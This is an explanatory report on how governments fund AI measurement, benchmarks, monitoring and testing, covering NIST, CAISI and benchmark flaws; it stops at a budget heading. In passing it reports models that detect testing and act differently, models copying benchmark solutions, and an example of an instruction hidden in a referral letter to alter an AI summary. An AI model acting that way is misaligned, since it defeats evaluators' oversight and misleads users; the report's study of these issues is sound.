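# Government roles in AI measurement science, safety research and public education

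## What governments can fund, and why markets may supply too little of it

Besides regulating, buying and using artificial intelligence (AI), governments can fund work that AI companies have little incentive to provide for everyone. This work includes measurement, safety research, public education and protective measures. In measurement, a national laboratory might work out how to tell whether a model that passes a mathematics test can solve new problems or has only memorised old ones. In safety research, a ministry might pay a university team to develop a way to detect when a model is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. In public education, a library might run a free evening class on what chatbots get wrong. Protective measures make it harder to harm society with AI, without changing the models themselves. For instance, a government might pay engineers to repair flaws in common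 software before an attacker uses AI to find them.

An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Alignment research is safety research on how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

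Measurement science, or metrology, is the study of how to measure something so that the results are valid, repeatable and comparable. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman list the field's open questions about AI. They write for CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. One of their main concerns is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. For example, a benchmark may record how often a model answers mathematics problems correctly, while people draw a broader conclusion about its "mathematical reasoning". They also find benchmark results without error bars, evaluations with no human score for comparison, and too little study of what happens once people start to use a system.

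### Public goods and the four roles

Economists call something a public good when many people can use it at once and it is hard to exclude those who don't pay, as with street lighting. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods because each user can wait for somebody else to pay.

In *The Economics of Metrology and Measurement*, a report for the UK's National Measurement Office, Swann (2009) applied this reasoning to measurement. Research on a new method has a high fixed cost, but sharing the result with one more user costs very little. Suppose a sound test for dangerous medical advice from chatbots costs $10 million to develop and is worth $500,000 to each of 100 hospitals, insurers and software firms. The test would be worth $50 million to them in total, but none would pay for it alone. A small group can sometimes form a club to share the cost, but when the beneficiaries are many and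 scattered, a public agency may have to organise and fund the project.

Swann finds the case for public money strongest for research on measurement, much weaker for building measuring tools, and weak or absent for everyday measurement, where the benefit goes mostly to the user. Applied to AI, this gives a government good reason to pay for research into how to test a model's reliability, but little reason to pay for a bank's routine checks on its own chatbot.

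Swann adds that a supplier whose product scores badly on some characteristic has no wish to draw attention to it, and that if only the supplier can measure that characteristic, customers cannot find out for themselves. AI developers similarly gain little from publishing results that embarrass them. Paying an outside evaluator only partly solves the problem. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that evaluators may face a conflict of interest when they take money from the developers they evaluate or sell services to them.

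Safety research has the features of a public good when its results are open. If a developer pays for a new safety technique and publishes it, competitors can use it for free. The developer can keep the technique secret to gain an advantage, but then other developers cannot use it in their models and outside researchers cannot check whether it works. Customers pay for reliability, so companies have commercial reasons to make their products reliable. Markets are more likely to underfund research that mainly benefits people who are not customers.

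Protective measures come closest to the textbook case of a public good. A repair to a free software library protects every organisation that runs the software, and an early warning of an epidemic helps people who did not pay for the detectors. Public education fits less well, because a school can charge for a place in a class and much of the benefit goes to the student. Other people benefit indirectly, since someone who recognises a faked voice or a confidently stated error is less likely to pass the harm on. Private teaching may also be one-sided, because a company that sells a chatbot has more reason to teach people how to use it than when not to use it.

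Markets supply some of what governments can fund. Link and Scott (2012), in *The Theory and Practice of Public-Sector R&D Economic Impact Analysis*, a planning report for NIST, class measurement and test methods as "quasi-public" goods, in which both industry and government invest. They advise NIST to confirm that there is a significant investment gap before it spends, and to find out who else might help close it. Confirming this is not easy. Tassey (2005), in *Underinvestment in Public Good Technologies*, observed that economists seldom quantify underinvestment, although it is the standard justification for research subsidies.

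Some opponents of government technology programmes prefer tax relief, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). AIP also reported a counterargument from a NIST paper, that tax incentives increase the kinds of research firms already do but are less effective at changing the mix. How strong that argument is for AI depends on what the market fails to supply. Tax relief will do little for a test that no company has reason to develop, and it will not make a company publish results it already holds.

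### The argument for public benchmarks

In the working paper *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue that governments should fund benchmarks as a public good. They begin by observing that benchmarks become less useful over time. As models improve, all the leading ones answer the easier questions correctly, so those questions no longer separate better models from worse ones. On SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, models passed the human score within eighteen months of its release. Leaks speed up the decline because once the questions appear in training data, a high score may reflect memorization.

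The paper expresses this in a simple model. A published score *s* is

*s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*

where *q* is the true quality of the AI system, *ξ* is systematic bias (from leaked questions, for example), *ε* is random noise and *B* is the validity of the benchmark. When *B* falls, the noise grows and the same score carries less information. A question contributes most to *B* when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best current models, and it contributes less the more it has leaked. New questions therefore have to become harder as models improve. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing them rises ever more steeply, because few experts are capable of it.

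The case for public money is that a private producer of a valid benchmark receives only part of its value to society, and so invests too little in it. A planner acting for society would weigh the full value of the benchmark against its cost, while the producer weighs only its own share. If that share is 20%, for example, the producer would turn down an improvement that costs $1 million and is worth $4 million to society, since it would get back only $800,000.

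Esposito and Zhang also model how developers might capture a test. The more a score matters for sales, reputation or regulation, the more a developer gains from influencing the choice of questions. They recommend publicly funded institutes, comparable to NIST or the UK's National Physical Laboratory, that are legally protected from the interests of the companies whose models they assess. Such an institute would keep its current questions secret but publish its procedures, including how it selects experts, checks for leaks and retires old questions.

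The proof compares a private producer with an ideal planner, who knows the social value of a benchmark and faces no lobbying. A real ministry may do better or worse than the market. The shortfall would be small if *α* were close to 1, but the size of *α* is unknown, and the paper lists it among the questions for future research.

The evidence for rising costs comes from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation and so has a commercial interest in such experts being seen as scarce. In its records on more than 1,000 professionals, the pay premium for the hardest quarter of tasks was about 28 percentage points higher than for the easiest quarter, after adjustment for field, credentials and experience. These data suggest that harder work costs more per hour, but they cannot establish whether the cost of a good benchmark question accelerates as models improve. The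 cost argument also assumes that human experts write the hard questions, so it would weaken if AI systems could write and check them.

A benchmark's published results are a public good, but the questions behind them fit that label less well. Esposito and Zhang call a benchmark non-rival, meaning that one group's use does not prevent another's. Yet in their own model exposure wears the questions out, which makes the stock of questions closer to a fishery that overuse can exhaust. An institute can also exclude people from the questions by keeping them secret.

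Keeping a benchmark's contents secret does not always improve it. Dave and colleagues simulated a market with six AI developers, one evaluator and 51 groups of customers, and compared public benchmarks with secret ones. Secrecy narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The researchers present the simulation as a source of hypotheses rather than predictions, so it is at most a reason for a public institute to check how secrecy affects each benchmark.

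### National measurement laboratories

The institutes that Esposito and Zhang have in mind follow a model more than a century old. Germany opened a national laboratory for physical measurement in 1887. In the United States, the federal Office of Weights and Measures had a staff of seven in 1899, including a messenger and a watchman. NIST's *Founding the National Bureau of Standards (1901-10)* puts the office's budget for the following year at $9,410. The office still had to send many electrical instruments to Germany and England for checking.

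According to NIST's *The Founding*, the lack of common standards caused problems for American industry. Electrical firms often ended up in court because of it, and one complaint was that the US gallon had eight different "authoritative" values. Some people disliked the idea of the federal government imposing standards on industry, but scientists and industrialists campaigned for a national laboratory, and in March 1901 Congress created the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST. NIST's *National Institute of Standards and Technology Gears Up to Celebrate Centennial* mentions another motive, competition with trading rivals that already had such laboratories.

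The Bureau began with 12 staff. It improved the standards for electrical measurement, then those for length, mass, temperature, light and time. It also prepared hundreds of standard samples, which were materials of known composition that factories could use to check their own analyses. These samples helped bring quality control into American industry. A fire in Baltimore in 1904 showed the danger of incompatible equipment. Firefighters came from as far away as New York, but few of their hoses fitted the hydrants, and more than 1,500 buildings burned down. The Bureau had already collected over 600 sizes and types of hose coupling, and after the fire it took part in choosing a national standard. The foreword to NIST's official history accepts that screw makers can agree on common sizes among themselves, and supports federal action only where agreement will not come otherwise.

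Britain set up a similar institution but controlled it differently. In 1898, a committee under the physicist Lord Rayleigh recommended a National Physical Laboratory (NPL) to verify instruments, test materials and determine physical constants. According to the National Archives' *Records of the National Physical Laboratory*, the Treasury provided the grant while the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, controlled the laboratory. Even after a government department took over the funding in 1918, the Society kept responsibility for the scientific programme, and representatives of industry held six seats on the executive committee. The laboratory became a privatised company in 1996.

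Much of NPL's early work was practical. It tested taximeters from 1907, at a peak of about 10,000 a year, began research on aircraft in 1908, and opened a 150-metre tank for ship research in 1911 (NPL, 2023). By 1920 it was routinely testing 1,000 to 1,500 items a year, including engines, chains and lubricants. Both laboratories have an interest in telling their histories as successes, and neither history shows what industry would have arranged without them.

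AI evaluation today has a problem similar to that of the eight gallons. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) describes a field whose practices and results researchers often cannot compare. The paper also sets out the limits of the parallel. A gallon measures one kind of quantity, whereas words such as "capability" and "robustness" cover several overlapping properties. Researchers have to infer these properties from indirect signs, the systems change over time, and a model that does well in one setting may do badly in another. A national laboratory for AI would have to define what it is measuring before it could standardise the measurement.

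### Tools and institutions

Running a laboratory is one of several tools a government can use. It can give grants, which pay for research before anyone knows the result, or offer prizes, which pay only for success. As a buyer, it can ask for evidence before it signs a contract. The Bureau of Standards did this with electric lamps, testing samples for federal orders of about 3 million lamps in the year to June 1921. Governments can also provide free data and computing power to researchers who could not afford them. Bringing companies, scientists and other governments together to agree on a method costs even less.

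Several kinds of institution can put these tools to use:

- A standards laboratory, such as NIST, develops methods of measurement and helps others to agree on them.
- A testing institute, such as CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the British science ministry, evaluates particular AI models, sometimes before their release.
- A research funder selects proposals from outside scientists and pays for the work.
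- A security agency combines secret information about attackers with the means to warn their likely targets.
- A school can teach almost every child, provided that its teachers know the subject.
- A public library offers adults free help and classes near their homes.
- A university carries out research and trains the specialists whom all the other institutions need.

Public funding can fail in its own ways. Politicians may punish findings they dislike. NIST's *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957* recounts how the US government fired the director of the Bureau of Standards in the early 1950s, and later rehired him, in a dispute over a battery additive. A public body may not be able to hire staff and publish methods quickly enough when new models appear every few months. The companies that provide access and expertise may end up shaping the tests. Public money may also pay for work that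 companies would have done anyway.

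## How NIST develops methods for measuring AI

A test of an AI model can give misleading results if the model has already seen the questions, the answer key is wrong, or nobody has clearly defined what the test should measure. In 2026, researchers reported each of these problems in widely used benchmarks. NIST is working on methods to address them and has made more progress on some than on others.

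### What goes wrong in AI tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that the AI developer OpenAI selected in 2024 from a larger benchmark. Each problem comes from the public records of an open-source software project, where one person reported a fault and another later repaired it. A model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and it passes if its repair satisfies a set of hidden tests. However, the human repair is also public, so it can end up in the data that developers use to train models.

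*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company looked for such leaks. OpenAI had its model GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem over 15 turns. For some problems, all three models reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the description. In one case, Google's model gave details of both, including line numbers, when given only the problem's identification code. GPT-5 could see the solutions, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much.

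OpenAI also found that many of the hidden tests were faulty. It selected 138 problems that one of its models did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems, or about 82. In one, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a correct repair that uses a different name fails. Because OpenAI audited only problems that were hard for the model, the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit.

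OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew this advice about five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher who read their reports judged 200 tasks to be broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each of the 286 tasks and judged 249 to be broken. Some tests required details that the instructions left out, and some instructions pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests were too weak to reject an incomplete repair.

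These faults can push a score up as well as down. The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 200 of the 731 tasks are broken, about 73% are sound, so the top model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7% of the benchmark. Some of these passes may be due to weak tests and others to copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so its audits would be more credible if an organization that sells no models repeated them.

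Keeping the questions secret protects them from leaks, but they can still contain errors. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked the problems, and all but a few are private. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% were faulty. In a May 2026 notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, it reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the corrected version of June 2026 repaired 135 problems and dropped 12, together 42% of the original 350. Secrecy may have let the errors go unnoticed, since few outsiders could check the answers. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

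A test with correct answers and no leaks can still measure the wrong thing. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 79 (38%) explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. The researchers compare this with temperature, whose scale depends on physical reference points such as the freezing point of water. Toxicity scores have no such reference point, so nobody knows whether a model with half the score exposes its users to half the harm.

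The review also found that 166 of the benchmarks (79%) relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail results. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those included a principled reason for the levels used. The tests in 143 benchmarks (68%) consisted of single exchanges. A chatbot that refuses one blunt request for dangerous advice would pass such a test, even if a user could get the same advice over ten messages.

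The review recommends weighting a model's failures by how often people make each type of request. On one benchmark, Anthropic's model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. In a large collection of real conversations, harmful requests about self-harm made up 5 in 10,000 queries, and those involving hate or toxicity made up 14 in 10,000. Multiplying each share by the rate at which the model failed to refuse gives about 1 failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate or toxicity. Similar benchmark scores can therefore correspond to quite different rates of failure in use. The calculation does not show which failures cause more harm, and it assumes that real users' requests resemble those in the benchmark.

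The 38% figure is a rough guide to construct validity, because a benchmark that refers to a regulation may still measure the wrong thing, and useful benchmarks may not refer to any framework. But it shows that most designers of safety tests decided for themselves what "safe" means, which makes the tests hard to compare.

### Open questions and draft guidelines

The list of open questions by Keller and colleagues covers nearly all of these problems. Its three parts deal with whether a measurement is valid, how to interpret the result, and how to measure AI systems in real use. Some questions concern the tests themselves, such as how far a score depends on the wording of the prompt, or how to tell how much of a test has leaked into the training data. Others concern the conclusions people draw, including how well a test before release predicts what happens afterwards.

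They also ask how to distinguish average performance from the best or worst case. A company that uses a model to sort its post may care mostly about the average, but a government checking whether a model could help someone make a weapon needs to know the most that a determined user could get out of it. A set of answers that is reassuring for the first purpose can be alarming for the second, so an evaluator has to decide on the purpose before choosing a measure.

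Another question is when one AI model can reliably grade the answers of another. Human graders are slow and expensive, but an AI grader may make its own mistakes. The list of questions shows where methods are missing, but it does not provide them or indicate which questions NIST will tackle first.

NIST has also drafted guidelines on automated benchmark tests (AI 800-2), which were open for public comment until the end of March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a voluntary procedure in which evaluators first define their objectives and select benchmarks, then run the tests, and finally analyse and report the results. For example, an agency that wants a chatbot to answer questions about tax would first decide which kinds of question matter and look for a benchmark that contains them. If no suitable benchmark exists, following the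 procedure carefully will not make up for the lack of one, and the agency will have to pay someone to write it.

### How certain a score is

NIST's most exact contribution concerns the uncertainty of a score. *New Report*, NIST's summary of its February 2026 publication AI 800-3, notes that evaluators often report a single percentage without making clear what it measures. It may be benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in the benchmark, or generalized accuracy, which is how well the model would do on the larger population of similar questions.

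Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, a score of 80%. The usual way to estimate the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028

or about 2.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 5.5 points. It therefore runs from about 74.5% to 85.5%. If evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated in this way would contain the true value.

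This interval is right for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, because chance affects a score in two ways. A model may answer the same question correctly on one occasion and wrongly on another, and a different set of 200 questions might have been easier or harder. The choice of questions adds uncertainty when the 200 questions stand for a wider class, but not when the evaluator only wants to know how the model does on these 200.

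To see how much difference this makes, suppose the model always answers 140 of the questions correctly, always gets 20 wrong, and answers the remaining 40 correctly half of the time. Its average score is again 160. On the fixed benchmark, only the 40 uncertain questions cause the score to vary. The standard error is then √(40 × 0.25) ≈ 3.2 questions, or 1.6 percentage points, and the interval is about 3.1 points either way. The evaluator can reduce this by asking each question several times and averaging the results:

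| | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each question asked once | ±3.1 points | ±5.5 points |
| Each question asked ten times | ±1.0 points | ±4.7 points |

Asking each question ten times almost removes the uncertainty about a model's score on the fixed benchmark, but it does little to reduce the uncertainty about the wider class of questions, because it gives no information about questions that were not asked. Reducing that uncertainty takes more questions, about four times as many to halve the interval. One model can therefore be clearly better than another on a benchmark without good evidence that it is better at that type of question in general, which is what most buyers want to know.

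AI 800-3 also recommends a method that is common in other fields, the generalized linear mixed model. Instead of just counting correct answers, it estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. In a simple version, the probability *p* that a model answers a question correctly satisfies

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

where *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. A model with an ability of 1.5 has a 73% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0.5, but only a 27% chance when the difficulty is 2.5. Because the method uses the results of all the models on all the questions, it can often give narrower intervals than simple counting.

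NIST applied the method to results from 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, chemistry was especially difficult for the models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. Either different things are difficult for AI models and people, or the labels were inaccurate. Difficulty estimates like these can also help evaluators find faulty questions, since a question that every strong model answers incorrectly is worth checking.

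The method can also separate two kinds of unreliability that an average score combines. A set of models scored roughly 83% on two tasks from another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. One task consisted of word problems about simple tables, and the other involved judging whether logical arguments were valid. The models were more consistent on the table task when a question was repeated, but their results varied more between questions. A user could plan for that variation by finding out which kinds of table cause errors, but inconsistent answers to the same logical argument are harder to plan for.

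The extra precision depends on extra assumptions about the data, and the intervals can mislead if those assumptions are wrong, though NIST notes that evaluators can check some of them. A more basic problem is that generalized accuracy treats the questions as a fair sample of a wider class. Benchmark writers rarely draw questions at random from a list of all possible ones, and the wider class may itself be unclear. Confidence intervals also account only for chance errors. If the answer key is wrong or the questions have leaked, adding more questions of the same kind will narrow the interval without correcting the error.

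### Monitoring after release

Even a sound test takes place before most people have used the system. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) covers problems that arise after deployment. Users ask things that testers did not think of, suppliers update their models, and the same prompt can produce different results on different days. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in normal use.

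The researchers held three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by subject, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers. This produced six categories of monitoring. For a hospital that uses an AI system to summarise patients' notes, they might mean the following:

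- Functionality: do the summaries still include the right doses after the supplier updates the model?
- Operations: does the system stay available when many wards use it at once?
- Human factors: do doctors notice mistakes in the summaries, or do they accept whatever they read?
- Security: could someone hide an instruction in a referral letter that changes the summary?
- Compliance: does the system follow the law on medical records?
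- Large-scale impacts: are patients better off?

Workshop participants brought up human factors more often, and security less often, than would be expected from the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected how people and AI systems interact. Another explanation is that the participants, who were not a random sample of users, had a particular interest in the subject.

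The main gap practitioners described was a lack of trusted standards for monitoring. They were often unsure what to measure, or what to do when they noticed something odd. Several public databases collect reports of AI incidents, but each has its own criteria, so adding up their figures would not give a reliable total. Model suppliers often do not know how customers use their models, and customers cannot see inside them. Employees may also use AI services through personal accounts that their employer does not know about.

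Better monitoring may also conflict with privacy. Records of what users typed would help a hospital investigate a harmful summary, but they contain personal data that the hospital may not be allowed to share. Publishing only aggregated patterns is one partial solution, which protects individuals but removes details an investigator might need.

AI 800-4 gives people who work on monitoring AI systems a common vocabulary and a list of obstacles, including the difficulty of hiring qualified AI experts. It does not explain how to monitor a system, and it leaves open who should be responsible, how often they should check, and how much of the work they can automate. Four of the report's eight writers had left NIST by the time it was published.

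### Tests on hidden data

To address the problem of leaked test questions, NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) runs models on data that their developers have not seen. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the programme started in July 2026 and its evaluation period began in August. The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

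In the programme's road map, NIST (2026) describes two ways to take part. An organisation can provide an original dataset and a task to perform on it, or it can submit a model. For example, a genetics laboratory with thousands of images it is unwilling to publish could give them to NIST and explain what a model should find in them. NIST would run each submitted model on the same images, score the results in the same way, and publish the scores with a measure of their uncertainty. The laboratory would learn which models suit its work without building its own test, and each developer would see how its model compares with others.

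The programme is still small. At its launch it had results from only one model, so it could not yet compare models. NIST plans to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tests, but the timing depends on NIST's capacity and on how many organisations take part. In the early phases, NIST will choose datasets partly for how easily it can add them, which may favour simple tasks over important ones.

NIST's *FAQs* warn that results on these tasks may not carry over to new data and tasks, but add that some generalization might be possible once the programme has many more tasks. This is again the problem of generalized accuracy, on a larger scale, because the model that does best on these three tasks may not be the best at analysing images in general.

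Hiding test data helps prevent leaks, but it also keeps outsiders from reporting mistakes in the answers. The experience with FrontierMath suggests that hidden answers therefore need especially thorough checks. The road map provides for common data and scoring but includes no procedure for independently auditing the answers. Secrecy may also become less effective over time, because a developer that submits many versions of a model and sees each score could gradually adjust the model to the test without seeing the questions.

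Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can stay away. NIST also intends to evaluate open-source models, which anyone can download, so it may not need their developers' help. For closed models, it depends on developers who want the comparison. CAISI has separate agreements with some leading developers for its own tests.

### The consortium

NIST does not have enough data or specialists of its own to develop methods for every field in which people use AI, so in early 2024 it set up the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which grew to more than 280 organisations. On 29 May 2026 NIST announced a wider scope and a new name, the NIST AI Consortium. It expected the consortium's work to resume "in earnest" in August. Organisations that want to join send a letter describing what they can contribute, and NIST chooses among them.

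MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, lists six task groups in the consortium. One is preparing text for a standard on how to test AI systems. The others deal with annotation for AI risks, evaluation methods, bias and other limitations of generative AI, chemical and biological security, and documentation cards, which briefly describe the contents and purpose of a model or dataset. The consortium is also meant to give members a place to share data and carry out a joint research plan.

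FedScoop describes the change as part of a trend away from safety under the Trump administration, whose AI Action Plan called for measurement science that would "promote the development of AI". The programme's groups on chemical and biological security and on AI risks suggest that it still covers safety. It is too early to judge what the groups will produce.

Developers in a consortium may also shape the methods in their own favour. NIST can reduce this risk by including independent scientists and customers, and by publishing the reasons for its choices.

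### How a method becomes a voluntary standard

A good method has limited value unless evaluators agree to use it. A voluntary standard is a document from a standards body that sets out an agreed way of doing something. Nobody has to follow it, although a buyer can require it in a contract and a law can refer to it. NIST develops methods, publishes guidelines and takes part in the work of standards bodies, where companies, scientists and governments negotiate the final text of standards. It does not usually issue voluntary standards itself.

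NIST is trying out a procedure for AI that it calls "zero drafts". It first publishes an outline and asks for comments. It then writes a full draft, revises it with the people who would use it, and submits it to a standards body, whose members can change the text before they adopt it. When NIST described the procedure in a March briefing (NIST, 2026), it had released two outlines, one on testing AI systems and one on documenting models and datasets, but no full draft.

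AI 800-3 could follow this route. A draft standard might require evaluators to say whether they are reporting benchmark or generalized accuracy, and to give a confidence interval for that type of accuracy. After comments and revisions, a standards body could adopt the requirement. A hospital could then ask every supplier for results that meet the standard and compare them without hiring a statistician to work out what each supplier meant.

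The transfer to a standards body also affects who controls the content. NIST can revise its own guidelines when the government asks it to. In the AI Action Plan, for example, the government told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Once an independent body adopts a standard, it is harder for one government to change, but NIST also has less control over it.

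A common objection is that standards develop more slowly than AI models. Rao and colleagues quote a warning by Manheim and others that "standards produced today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year". The history of the coding benchmarks supports this, as OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro lasted about five months. A standards body may need longer than that to agree on a first draft.

NIST replies that zero drafts should speed up the process and allow more people to take part. If a standards body receives a text that has already been through public comment, its members can start with the remaining disagreements instead of writing a first draft. This is plausible, but NIST has not yet shown how much time it saves. Zero drafts can shorten only the early stages, because the standards body still has to reach agreement at its own pace. Wider participation may also slow the process, because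 more people means more comments to resolve.

The strength of the objection depends on what a standard contains. A standard that names a particular benchmark will go out of date when the questions leak or the best models can answer nearly all of them. A rule about how to calculate and report uncertainty can last much longer, because the statistical methods do not change when a new model comes out. Rules for monitoring AI agents, which carry out tasks with other software, probably fall in between, because both the agents and the software they use keep changing.

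## The US testing centre: money, mandate and independence

CAISI, a small centre inside NIST, has the main responsibility in the US government for applying AI measurement methods to real models. Its staff are respected, but it has no legal powers, its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has had no permanent director since July 2026.

### Three names

The Biden administration announced the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Its work depended on voluntary cooperation. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026), leading AI companies agreed to share details of their models with the institute and to follow the administration's guidelines on tests and transparency reports.

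In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A month later, the AI Action Plan gave it the further task of studying Chinese frontier models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and publishing the results "as appropriate". The Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) quotes this instruction in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. The new name dropped the word "safety", but the centre continued to test American models. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cited two people familiar with the centre, who said it was still testing and researching frontier models as it always had. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI.

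By November 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. President Trump had started to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in September, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports. The centre's basic job is still to assess the safety of new AI models.

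The centre's job has no basis in law. Transformer lists its main responsibilities as managing voluntary testing agreements with AI companies, evaluating foreign models and, in theory, coordinating federal agencies on AI risks. A president can change any of these, and no company or agency has to act on the centre's findings.

### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so CAISI could test this one on rented servers without the developer's help. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

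CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields. The cyber benchmark consists of 285 difficult hacking exercises. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, a model has to rewrite a software tool in another programming language. The percentages show how many tasks each model solved:

| Field and benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber: CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
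| Software: SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software: PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science: FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science: GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning: ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| Mathematics: OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics: PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics: SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

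To combine these results, CAISI fitted the simple equation of ability and difficulty from the discussion of AI 800-3 above. It weighted each field equally and scored ability on a scale where every 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 has about a 75% chance and GPT-5.5 about 93%. GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, but the margins of error overlap, so it may be as capable as DeepSeek V4.

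DeepSeek V4 came close to the best model on science and mathematics tests but fell far behind on PortBench and on tests of hacking and abstract reasoning. One explanation is that developers tune their models to well-known public tests, while PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are not public. Another is that the mathematics tests have become too easy, with several scores close to 100%. Either way, the measured lag depends on the mix of tests, and an evaluator who gave more weight to mathematics would have found a smaller one.

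CAISI took some precautions against bias. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It used the settings that DeepSeek recommends, and it reproduced the company's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that the model was running properly. These precautions matter because CAISI is not neutral. Its budget request refers to America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", and a report that puts a Chinese model eight months behind suits that purpose.

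The evaluation has other weak points. DeepSeek's score on the hacking exercises is an estimate from a subset of them. SWE-bench Verified has the faults that OpenAI found, and CAISI says its own scores on it tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in set-up. Outsiders cannot repeat the PortBench test. The results also cover only the model's capabilities and its cost, which was lower than GPT-5.4 mini's on five of the seven benchmarks compared (ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher). CAISI's first study of the company's models, in September 2025, also covered security and censorship (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*).

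Even with these limits, the report gave the public a comparison that the market had not supplied, from an organisation that did not sell AI models. DeepSeek had published the comparisons in which it looked equal to the leaders, and its American competitors would have had a motive to publish ones in which it looked worse. A software firm choosing a model could read both DeepSeek's figures and CAISI's for free.

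CAISI can also influence what the government buys. NIST announced an agreement under which CAISI will help the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, evaluate AI models for USAi, the agency's AI platform for government staff. These evaluations can be useful without a published report, because the agency can decline to buy a model that fails, but they help nobody outside the government unless the results are published.

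### The budget

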